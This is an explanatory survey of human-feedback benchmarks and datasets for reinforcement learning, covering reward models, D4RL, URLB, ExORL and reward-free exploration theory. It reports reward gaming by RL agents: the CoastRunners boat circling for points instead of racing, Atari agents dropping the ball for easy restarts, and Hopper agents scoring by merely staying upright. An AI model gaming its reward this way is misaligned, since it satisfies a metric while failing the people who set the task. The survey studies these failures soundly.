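# Human-feedback datasets and benchmarks for reinforcement learning: their history and the case for standardising them

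## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and what a benchmark contains

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the program instead learns from people who show it what to do or judge what it has done. Companies now use the method to train chatbots, but researchers developed much of it on video games and simulated robots, where it is easy to check whether the learning succeeded.

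### Agent, policy, reward and return

The Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source RL software, documents a standard control task called *Hopper*, in which a simulated one-legged robot, made of a torso, thigh, leg and foot, has to hop forwards. The program controlling the robot is the agent. At each step it receives 11 numbers, which give the robot's height, angles and velocities, and outputs three, the torques to apply at the joints. Its policy is the rule that turns the 11 numbers into the three, and is usually a neural network.

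The reward function gives a number to each step:

reward = 1 (while the robot is upright) + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second with every torque at 0.5 receives a reward of 1 + 2 − 0.00075, just under 3, at each step. The episode ends when the robot falls or tilts too far, or after 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so a robot that keeps this up for all 1,000 steps has a return of just under 3,000. RL algorithms search for a policy that maximises expected return, though most of them count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

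The designers wanted the robot to hop, but the formula has no term for hopping. It rewards speed, staying upright and using little effort, which they expected would lead to hopping. Even this short formula had a bug for years. Before version 5 of the task, the robot received the reward of 1 for being upright on every step, including a step on which it had fallen.

### Why rewards are hard to write

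The best-known case of a reward going wrong comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that they should finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

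The learning algorithm worked, but the reward was faulty. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as reward shaping, which means giving small rewards on the way to a goal because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which means (roughly) that the agent loses on leaving a position whatever it gained by reaching it, so going in circles earns nothing. The lagoon targets were not potential-based, because they rewarded the agent again on every lap.

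Somebody could presumably have written a better reward for the boat race, but it is much less clear how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and if it only roughly approximated what people want, the robot, like the boat, could earn a high reward without doing what they want.

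People can supply the missing information in several forms. A demonstration is a recording of somebody doing the task, which the agent can copy or use to infer a reward. A comparison is a judgement about which of two clips of behaviour is better. A rating is a grade for a single clip, such as good, average or bad.

A person must be able to do a task to demonstrate it, and few people could steer a many-jointed robot with a non-human body. A person giving comparisons only has to recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

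### Fitting a reward model and training on it

Christiano and colleagues train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict reward from people's comparisons, and the agent learns from those predictions. Having a person give the reward at every step would take far too much human time, since deep RL can take thousands of hours of experience and somebody would have to watch all of it.

The method has two steps, and training keeps returning to both:

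1. Fit the reward model. Software picks pairs of segments (clips one or two seconds long) from the agent's behaviour. A person marks one as better, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the pair is dropped from the data. The reward model then trains on all the answers so far.
2. Train the policy. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted reward, which produces new behaviour to cut into clips.

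Collecting new comparisons repeatedly matters because a policy trained against a fixed reward model can exploit that model's mistakes, much as the boat exploited the lagoon. If people see the strange new behaviour, they can mark it down. The amount of feedback needed was modest. Contractors given at most two sentences describing the task took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

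Fitting the reward model requires some link between rewards for single steps and choices between whole clips. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the predicted reward summed over segment A, in other words the segment's return. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A has a return of 5 and B a return of 4, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. This depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 105 and 104 also give 0.73. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

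Training consists of lowering the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the answers:

loss = −Σ [y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A)]

Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, an answer of A adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer of B adds 1.31, so answers to which the reward model gave a lower probability change it more.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, because adding 10 to the reward for every step leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the model's output to have a mean of zero. The formula also makes a mistake almost impossible when the gap in reward is large, whereas real people misjudge or misclick at some steady rate. To allow for this, Christiano's group assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, which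 lowers the 0.73 probability to 0.71 and means that no prediction can exceed 0.95. Finally, the formula assumes that a clip's appeal is a plain sum over its steps, with the ending counting no more than the beginning.

### Offline RL and D4RL

In offline RL, unlike the settings described so far, the algorithm has to learn the best policy it can from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without trying anything out. This is useful where practice is costly or dangerous, as in driving or medicine. It also suits research on human feedback because the clips never change, so one group can pay people to label them and everybody else can reuse the labels. However, the new policy may favour actions that rarely appear in the recordings, and the algorithm can't gather new experience to correct wrong guesses about them.

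*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is the collection of datasets that most work in this area uses. An algorithm trains on one of the datasets, typically about a million steps, and researchers then run the trained policy in a simulator and add up the task's own reward. Each dataset's name combines the task with a label for the source of the behaviour.

| Label | Source of the behaviour | Example, with number of steps |
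| --- | --- | --- |
| random | a policy with random, untrained weights | hopper-random, 1,000,000 |
| medium | a partly trained policy, its training stopped early | hopper-medium, 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything recorded during training up to the medium level | hopper-medium-replay, 200,920 |
| medium-expert | medium and expert behaviour in equal parts | hopper-medium-expert, 2,000,000 |
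| expert | a fully trained policy | hammer-expert, 1,000,000 |
| human | 25 demonstrations by a person | hammer-human, 11,310 |
| cloned | half demonstrations, half a policy that imitates them | hammer-cloned, 1,000,000 |

The "hammer" data come from Adroit, a simulated robot hand that also opens doors, twirls a pen and moves a ball. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through mazes of three sizes. The labels "play" and "diverse" refer to how the researchers chose its starting points and goals.

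The variety in D4RL was deliberate. Earlier offline datasets came from partly trained agents, and on those even simple baselines did about as well as newly proposed algorithms. D4RL separated the methods better. On its four datasets from the medium and large ant mazes, conservative Q-learning was the only method tested by Fu and colleagues that scored above 10 out of 100.

That "out of 100" is the expert-normalised score:

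score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

On Hopper, the expert's return is 3,234 and the random policy's is about −20. The BEAR algorithm, trained on hopper-medium, reached a return of 1,674.5, which is a normalised score of 52.1. Scores can exceed 100, as when plain imitation of the hopper-medium-expert data scored 111.9.

The scale makes tasks look more comparable than they are, because the "expert" varies. For Hopper it is a policy trained by RL, for the simplest mazes a hand-designed controller, and for AntMaze an estimate of the highest possible score. An average over all of D4RL therefore combines scores measured against different standards. Scores from different collections are even harder to compare. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) call D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark", although it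 depends on simulator software that nobody maintains now. They regenerated its maze, hand and kitchen tasks on current software and added a separate set of locomotion data with stronger experts. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, their expert's return is 1.49 times that of the D4RL expert, so a policy that scores 100 on D4RL would score roughly 67 on the newer scale.

### Environment, dataset and benchmark

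*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an environment by a function that starts an episode, a function that carries out an action, and the sets of possible observations and valid actions. Hopper is one such environment, but two groups could train agents in it for different lengths of time and report different quantities. The same problem arises with the hopper-medium dataset, because anybody can download it and measure whatever they like.

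A benchmark consists of tasks, data, a metric and a protocol, all fixed in advance so that groups working independently can compare results. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define it as data plus a metric that are taken to represent some task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted for comparing methods. Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025), in *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, also require a reference solution and a protocol for reproducing it. They surveyed scientific benchmarks and found that many fall short, often because they are datasets released without concrete tasks or defined metrics.

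The protocol is the easiest part of a benchmark to overlook. Under D4RL's protocol, researchers tune an algorithm's settings on some datasets (such as halfcheetah-medium) and report results on others (such as hopper-medium), because repeated tuning in the simulator overstates the performance of a method that is supposed to work without one. Version numbers are also part of the protocol. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), Gymnasium's predecessor, introduced them for its environments so that results would stay meaningful as the software changed. Version 5 of Hopper fixed the upright bonus, for example, so returns from versions 4 and 5 are sums of slightly different rewards. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state such specifications explicitly, along with the experiment's length and the rate at which they discount later rewards.

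A benchmark can have all its parts and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, with the game's score as the metric, so the boat in the lagoon counted as a better racer than the human players. Raji and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, meaning how well the data and the metric represent the task people claim to be testing.

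A benchmark that uses human feedback also has to hold fixed who gives it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes human-in-the-loop interactions in its definition of a benchmark. Christiano's group tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks that they had slightly modified, using their own contractors and instructions. If another group gets better results with other people on the unmodified tasks, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm, the tasks or the people made the difference.

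*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argued that preference-based RL, the branch that learns from comparisons, lacked a standard benchmark, which made it hard to measure progress or compare design decisions across papers. Three years later, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) still found widely used, unified benchmarks lacking. Several benchmarks for comparisons had appeared by then, including B-Pref, but Yuan's group objected that they all used scripted teachers, programs that answer in place of a person by looking up the task's true reward.

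## Four meanings of "reward-free"

A scripted teacher can only look up a task's true reward if the task has one. Yet Yuan and colleagues, who tested scripted teachers alongside crowd workers, call the offline datasets they used "reward-free". They mean that the learning algorithm gets the recordings without reward labels, and they then add the labels themselves. Other researchers use the word for agents that explore before anybody gives them a task, or for tasks that have no reward function. We can distinguish these uses by who has a reward and when they use it.

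| Meaning | What the learner gets | Who holds a reward, and when they use it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden reward | the task without its reward | the researchers, to score the finished policy | Hopper, learned from comparisons and scored by its usual return |
| Missing labels | recorded behaviour with no rewards attached | whoever labels the recordings before training, with a formula or a reward model | a D4RL dataset without its reward column |
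| Late reward | free practice first, the reward afterwards | the researchers, who reveal it when the practice ends | a simulated walker that explores and then has to learn to run |
| No written reward | instructions, demonstrations or feedback | nobody, so people judge the results | building a house in Minecraft, a task from the BASALT competition |

Language-model researchers also use "reward-free" to describe a type of algorithm. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) calls a method reward-free if it trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without fitting a reward model first. The four meanings in the table instead describe what information exists and who has it.

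### Exploration before the reward arrives

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines the late-reward meaning precisely. Its motivation is that engineers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and training an agent from scratch after every change wastes a lot of experience. Exploring once and reusing the recordings for each new reward might be more efficient.

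Their environment has S states and A possible actions, an episode lasts H steps, and the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. The problem has two phases:

1. Exploration. The agent plays K episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no reward.
2. Planning. Somebody reveals a reward function. The agent has to compute a policy from the recordings alone, and the policy's expected return must be within ε of the best possible.

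The reward can be any function, even one an adversary designed to make the recordings useless. An exploration method is good if it needs few episodes, so theorists try to bound K, the number of episodes.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm explores using rewards it creates itself. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then runs an existing RL algorithm to find policies that get there. It then runs policies picked at random from these and records what happens. From these records it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a standard planning method can then use the estimates to find a policy for any reward. The algorithm ignores states that are almost unreachable, because a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes hardly affects the return.

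For small ε, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes required is

at most H⁵S²A/ε², and at least H²S²A/ε²

whereas an agent that knows its one reward in advance needs about H²SA/ε². Preparing for every possible reward therefore costs at least S times as much. In a maze with 100 squares, that means on the order of 100 times as many episodes. Roughly, an agent with one reward only has to estimate how good an action's outcome is on average, while an agent preparing for all rewards has to estimate the probability of each of the S outcomes. So exploring once only pays off for somebody who expects to try more than about S rewards, if the alternative is to start afresh for each one.

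*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improved on the upper bound with a simpler algorithm. The dependence on S is a bigger problem, because Hopper's 11 readings vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) deals with this by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, which gives a bound of about d³H⁶/ε² episodes. If instead only the optimal action values are linear, the number of episodes grows exponentially with H, according to the summary of that result in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021).

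All of these bounds count episodes and treat the reward as free and exact. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward isn't usually the statistical obstacle, since the agent has to visit every important state many times anyway. That is true if the environment gives a reward at each visit. With human feedback, the judgements are the expensive part, and the bounds don't count how many a person would have to give.

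### URLB

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, turned the same idea into a benchmark for neural networks. The name stands for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Earlier papers on reward-free pre-training had used different tasks, procedures and RL algorithms, so Laskin's group fixed all of these. It has twelve tasks in three domains:

- a two-legged walker that has to stand, walk, flip or run
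- a four-legged robot that has to stand, walk, jump or run
- a Jaco robot arm that has to reach one of four positions

An agent first practises in a domain for up to 2 million steps without the task's reward. It then trains on one task, with the reward, for 100,000 steps. The researchers report its score as a percentage of the score of an ordinary RL agent trained with the reward for 2 million steps, and they consider the benchmark solved when a method gets close to 100 per cent.

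During practice the agent maximises an intrinsic reward, a number computed from its own experience. The eight methods differ only in how they compute it. ICM rewards the agent for reaching states that a learned model failed to predict. Its known flaw is the "noisy TV" problem, in which pure noise stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it. Disagreement trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ, which avoids the flaw because their predictions converge for noise too. RND rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. APT and ProtoRL reward the agent for spreading its visits over many different states. DIAYN, SMM and APS train a set of skills and, roughly, reward the agent for making each skill recognisable from the states it leads to.

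None of the eight methods solved the benchmark. The best reached 40 to 70 per cent, and most lost 20 to 50 per cent when they had to work from images instead of exact positions and velocities. With exact readings, a network with no pre-training was competitive with most of the methods. In 9 of 18 experiments, performance stayed flat or fell as pre-training got longer. On the four-legged walking task with exact readings, an agent with no pre-training reached a return of 229, while RND reached 826 and ICM only 143 after 2 million steps of pre-training.

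The ranking also depended on how much practice the protocol allowed. After only 100,000 steps, APS had the best scores on all four tasks for the four-legged robot (664 on walking, where the next best method had 265). In the main results, however, no skill-based method led on any task. Laskin and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments made such methods look better than they are. In OpenAI Gym's locomotion tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the task even without a reward. Hidden-reward tests on Hopper can have the same defect. URLB's episodes have a fixed length, so an agent can stay down for a whole episode, and the skills that are easiest to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the floor.

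The judgment that nobody had solved URLB dates from 2021. A paper titled *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* appeared in 2022.

### ExORL

URLB evaluates the pre-trained agent, whereas *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the recordings. This brings the experiment closer to the one Jin and colleagues analysed. In the paper's framework, ExORL (exploratory data for offline RL), an agent first explores without a task reward, usually for a million steps. The researchers then choose a task and use its reward function to label every recorded step. Finally, an offline algorithm learns a policy from the labelled data. ExORL therefore combines two meanings of "reward-free", a late reward and missing labels.

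The group collected data with URLB's eight methods and with random actions, then trained five algorithms on that data. Plain TD3, which was designed for agents that can keep collecting data as they learn, usually beat three algorithms built for offline data. Those three are designed to limit errors in estimating actions that rarely appear in the data. Yarats and colleagues think this protection is less necessary when exploration has covered more of the possibilities.

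They also compared exploratory data with the kind that D4RL mostly contains. They trained one agent to make the walker stand, saved everything it did, and used those recordings to learn standing, walking, running and flipping. Exploratory recordings gave 106 per cent better performance on average over the four tasks. The ranking of the algorithms also changed. TD3+BC, an offline variant of TD3, did best on the single-task recordings, while plain TD3 did best on the exploratory ones. When only a quarter of the data was exploratory, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as when all of it was. On the Jaco arm, however, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which spent too much time in useless positions outside the workspace.

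### Zero-shot methods in 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to remove the training that follows the reward. A zero-shot method pre-trains on reward-free recordings, then picks a policy once it is given a reward, without updating its networks. The standard example is forward-backward representation learning, or FB. For each of a large family of policies, FB learns how likely the policy is to reach each state later. A policy's expected return depends only on those probabilities and the reward at each state, so FB can choose between policies once it has a new reward.

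*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that, in a finite environment, a perfect representation for all rewards needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. The paper also presents a simpler version of FB, which learns about only the policy that collected the data and improves on it by a single step. This version performed 24 per cent better than FB on average across ten domains.

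ExORL remains a common test for this work. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with FB and with several from 2025, including TD-JEPA, LoLA and ReLA. But papers use slightly different versions of ExORL. That paper has 16 tasks, while *ABI* (2026) has 20 for the same four simulated bodies. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has 16, but with images as input and the Jaco arm as one of the bodies. Averages from these papers are therefore not directly comparable. Even a single method can be hard to reproduce. *SUAF* (2026) reports that the public code for Zheng's method specifies a network of three layers with a width of 256, while its paper gives two layers with a width of 512.

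### Three hard cases

MineRL Diamond, a competition to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, isn't reward-free under any of the four meanings, because it gave entrants a reward to train on as well as human demonstrations. It can be mistaken for a test of learning without rewards because demonstrations can replace a reward.

D4RL with its rewards removed fits two of the meanings. Yuan and colleagues fit a reward model to people's comparisons and use it to fill in the missing labels. They then score the trained policy with the task's original reward, which was hidden during training. If the annotators preferred a slow, tidy hop to a fast one, a policy that pleased them would score lower. Traces of the reward also remain in the recordings, since many come from agents that trained on it. As Yarats and colleagues point out, copying the behaviour, which needs no reward labels, can often do very well on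 such data, as it did on hopper-medium-expert.

COACH is harder to place. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed it for a person who watches an agent and praises or scolds its actions. It has no reward function and doesn't treat the praise as a reward, because an experiment with a virtual dog found that people's feedback depends on how the agent behaved earlier. Participants had to train the dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, and rated each move from −50 to 50. For the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog behaved acceptably. On average, participants rated its first move in that episode +9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

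A reward function would have given that move the same number every time. The participants were apparently judging improvement, which is closer to what RL researchers call the advantage:

advantage of an action = expected return after taking it − expected return from the policy's usual behaviour

Once the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, however large its reward. COACH uses the person's feedback in place of an ordinary algorithm's estimate of the advantage, which makes praised actions more likely and scolded ones less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the same method to neural networks, with feedback of −1, 0 or 1.

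This makes COACH an algorithm for learning from people, but which meaning of reward-free applies depends on the task, not on the name of the signal. COACH has no reward on a task that nobody has written one for, and a hidden reward in a simulator whose reward the researchers keep for scoring. The meaning also depends on the task in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), which uses the phrase "reward-free policy learning" for an agent that learns when a person steps in to correct it. (A different algorithm, also called COACH, appears in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), where people's feedback adjusts the policy directly.)

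### Why results do not carry over

Under the protocol in *SUAF*, a zero-shot method tested on ExORL receives the reward for 100,000 recorded steps once it is given the task. A formula computes those rewards instantly. A person who took three to five seconds over each, as Christiano's contractors did to compare two clips, would need between 83 and 139 hours. Their answers would contain mistakes, and might drift as the dog trainers' did. *ABI* also uses the reward to choose its settings, by running ten development episodes for each task before the final test. Without a written reward, somebody would have to watch and judge those episodes for every setting considered.

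Success with human feedback on D4RL doesn't carry over to exploration either. The algorithm learns from existing recordings, many of which show competent behaviour, so it never has to explore. The change in ranking between TD3 and TD3+BC suggests that even the choice of algorithm may not transfer.

The walker's flip shows how one behaviour can fall under different meanings of "reward-free". URLB defines a good flip with a formula, and APS reached a return of 638 under that formula after 100,000 steps of practice. Yuan and colleagues taught a walker to do repeated front flips from 200 human comparisons, after 20,000 steps of exploration on an intrinsic reward. They report that it flips fluently, and show pictures. The two results can't be compared, because the first measures agreement with a formula and the second is the researchers' own opinion of how the flips looked.

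## Standard tasks with the reward hidden from the learner

To avoid a conflict between a formula and a person's opinion, a researcher can hide a standard task's reward from the learner and use it to score the policy. Since 2017 this has been the usual way to test methods that learn from human feedback in video games and simulated robotics. The scores are easy to produce and compare, but a high score doesn't always mean that the agent learned anything from the feedback.

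### Small problems, 2011 to 2016

Early work on preference-based RL, which Christian Wirth and colleagues surveyed in 2017, mostly used small problems that each group designed for itself. Christiano and colleagues describe the two lines of work closest to their own. Riad Akrour's group used small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. In 2012, Aaron Wilson's group assumed that the reward measured the distance to some unknown target policy, and drew the answers to their comparison questions from their own statistical model instead of asking people. Because such answers always fit the learner's assumptions, the results are weak evidence of how well it would learn from people.

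Christiano's group included a pole-balancing task because they thought it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier work. Their harder robotics tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because they asked people to compare short clips, which are quicker to judge than the whole trajectories Akrour's group used.

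### Atari and MuJoCo

The 2017 paper uses eight robotics tasks, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and seven Atari games. For each task, it trains agents on human comparisons, on comparisons from an error-free scripted teacher, and on the true reward.

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on all the robotics tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano's group suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also credited behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. There they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright.

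The Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 labels per game, and the results were usually similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of scripted labels. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match ordinary RL or come close. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on scripted labels improved a lot but did not match it. With human labels, the Q*bert agent failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward, because agents rarely overtook other cars by chance and people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each of these results from human labels comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the labels for two of the robotics tasks.

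*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations by an expert player. The agent first imitates the demonstrations, then improves by learning from a reward model trained on comparisons. The experiments used nine games and up to 6,800 labels per game, which would take a person about nine hours at the paper's rate of 750 an hour. The table compares the scores of agents trained using a full set of scripted labels with those of a similar agent trained on the true reward.

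| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the learned reward outscored the agent trained on the true reward in two games and reached 62 to 79 per cent of that agent's score in four others. It received feedback on less than 1 per cent of its experience, whereas the other agent received the true reward at every step.

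When people replaced the scripted teacher, scores were similar on most games, better on Beamrider and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People gave wrong answers 5 to 10 per cent of the time, which had little effect except on Montezuma's Revenge. Their goals also differed slightly from those of the game designers. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised the agent for dying, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. All of this counts as failure under the hidden score, although the agent had partly learned what its annotators were teaching.

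The score also depends heavily on the underlying RL algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the 2017 paper's actor-critic algorithm with one based on deep Q-learning. Without demonstrations, the new system's score rose from 0 to 1,600 on Enduro but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 on Beamrider. Neither difference shows that one way of using the comparisons is better than the other.

### Tasks that reveal their own goal

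Christiano's group already knew in 2017 that ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent a hint about the task. In the robotics tasks, they therefore replaced these endings with a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from the feedback. On Atari, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or the game had ended. Ibarz and colleagues did the same, and also blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent couldn't read its reward there.

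Removing episode endings to close this leak changed the tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the very low Seaquest scores to this change. The player in Seaquest commands a submarine that has to surface for air. Without episode endings, the penalty for losing the game was small compared with the benefit of staying down longer to shoot enemies, so the agent never learned to surface.

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) propose a competition with Minecraft tasks that have no reward function. They argue that standard RL tasks reveal their goal even when the reward is hidden, and they offer two pieces of evidence against using such tasks instead.

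The first comes from agents driven by curiosity, which get an intrinsic reward for reaching states they failed to predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained such agents on 54 standard environments, including Atari games, without any of the designers' rewards. The agents still scored surprisingly well on those rewards. Shah's group explain that in many Atari games an agent that doesn't take the winning actions gets stuck or dies. A curious agent has an incentive to avoid this, since dying probably sends it back to an opening it can already predict.

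The second example is about Hopper. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. In a common version, the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the behaviour is the expert's. A discriminator stuck at D = 1/2 can't tell the two apart, and the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, at every step. According to Shah's group, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues found that an agent trained on this constant reached a return of 1,000 on Hopper. The agent only had to keep the episode going. Hopper gives a reward of 1 for each upright step, so a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps has a return of about 1,000, which is 31 on D4RL's scale, where the expert scores 100.

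The sign of the constant matters because an agent that receives −1 at every step does best to end the episode as soon as possible. This is useful in a maze but harmful on Hopper, where the episode ends when the robot falls. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that adversarial imitation algorithms had biases of this kind in their reward functions, which work well in some environments and lead to poor behaviour in others. A difference in the constant could therefore change how two such algorithms rank on Hopper.

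The Hopper trick wouldn't have worked in Christiano's version of the task, because if all episodes have the same length, a constant reward gives every policy the same return. The curiosity result is harder to dismiss. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah points out that there are few reasonable goals in a game such as Pong, where you either hit the ball back or lose. Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 experiments included agents with only a curiosity reward, so they don't show how much of the score came from the feedback. In some games, though, the environment clearly didn't provide enough information, since the agents of Ibarz and colleagues made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without demonstrations.

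Behaviour that the environment doesn't encourage gives better evidence that comparisons can convey a goal. Christiano's group taught the Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and another robot to run on one leg with 800. Neither behaviour has a hidden reward, so the evidence is a set of videos.

### Trivial rewards on D4RL

Offline datasets offer another way for a task to reveal its goal, because the recordings may already show somebody doing it. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for this directly. They were developing a method called OPRL, which picks pairs of clips from a fixed dataset, asks for comparisons, fits a reward model, labels the whole dataset with it and runs an offline RL algorithm. Before testing the method, they wanted to know on which D4RL tasks the reward made any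 difference. (Pedro Freire and colleagues, who built the DERAIL tests for imitation learning, had reported in 2020 that a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere was often enough on standard RL tasks.)

They trained offline algorithms on each dataset three times, with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. They ran four algorithms: advantage-weighted regression (AWR), BCQ, BEAR and conservative Q-learning. The table they published covers AWR alone, averaged over three seeds, meaning three training runs with different random numbers. To summarise the damage from a trivial reward, they compute

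degradation = 100 × max(T − best, 0) / (T − worst)

where T is the return with the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of three returns: with the average reward, with zero reward, and from a random policy. A degradation of 0 means that something uninformative did as well as the true reward.

On Maze2D-umaze, where a ball has to roll to a target in a small maze, training with the true reward gave a score of 104.4, training with the average reward gave 56.5, and a random policy scored 49.5. The degradation is 47.9/54.9, or about 87 per cent. On HalfCheetah-medium, where the task is to run fast, replacing a million reward labels with their average lowered the score only from 4,096.0 to 3,984.4. A random policy scored −285.8, so the degradation is 111.6/4,381.8, or 2.5 per cent.

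| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3 |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3 |
| Flow-merge-random (traffic) | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7 |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5 |
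| Hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0.0 |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0 |
| Hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0 |

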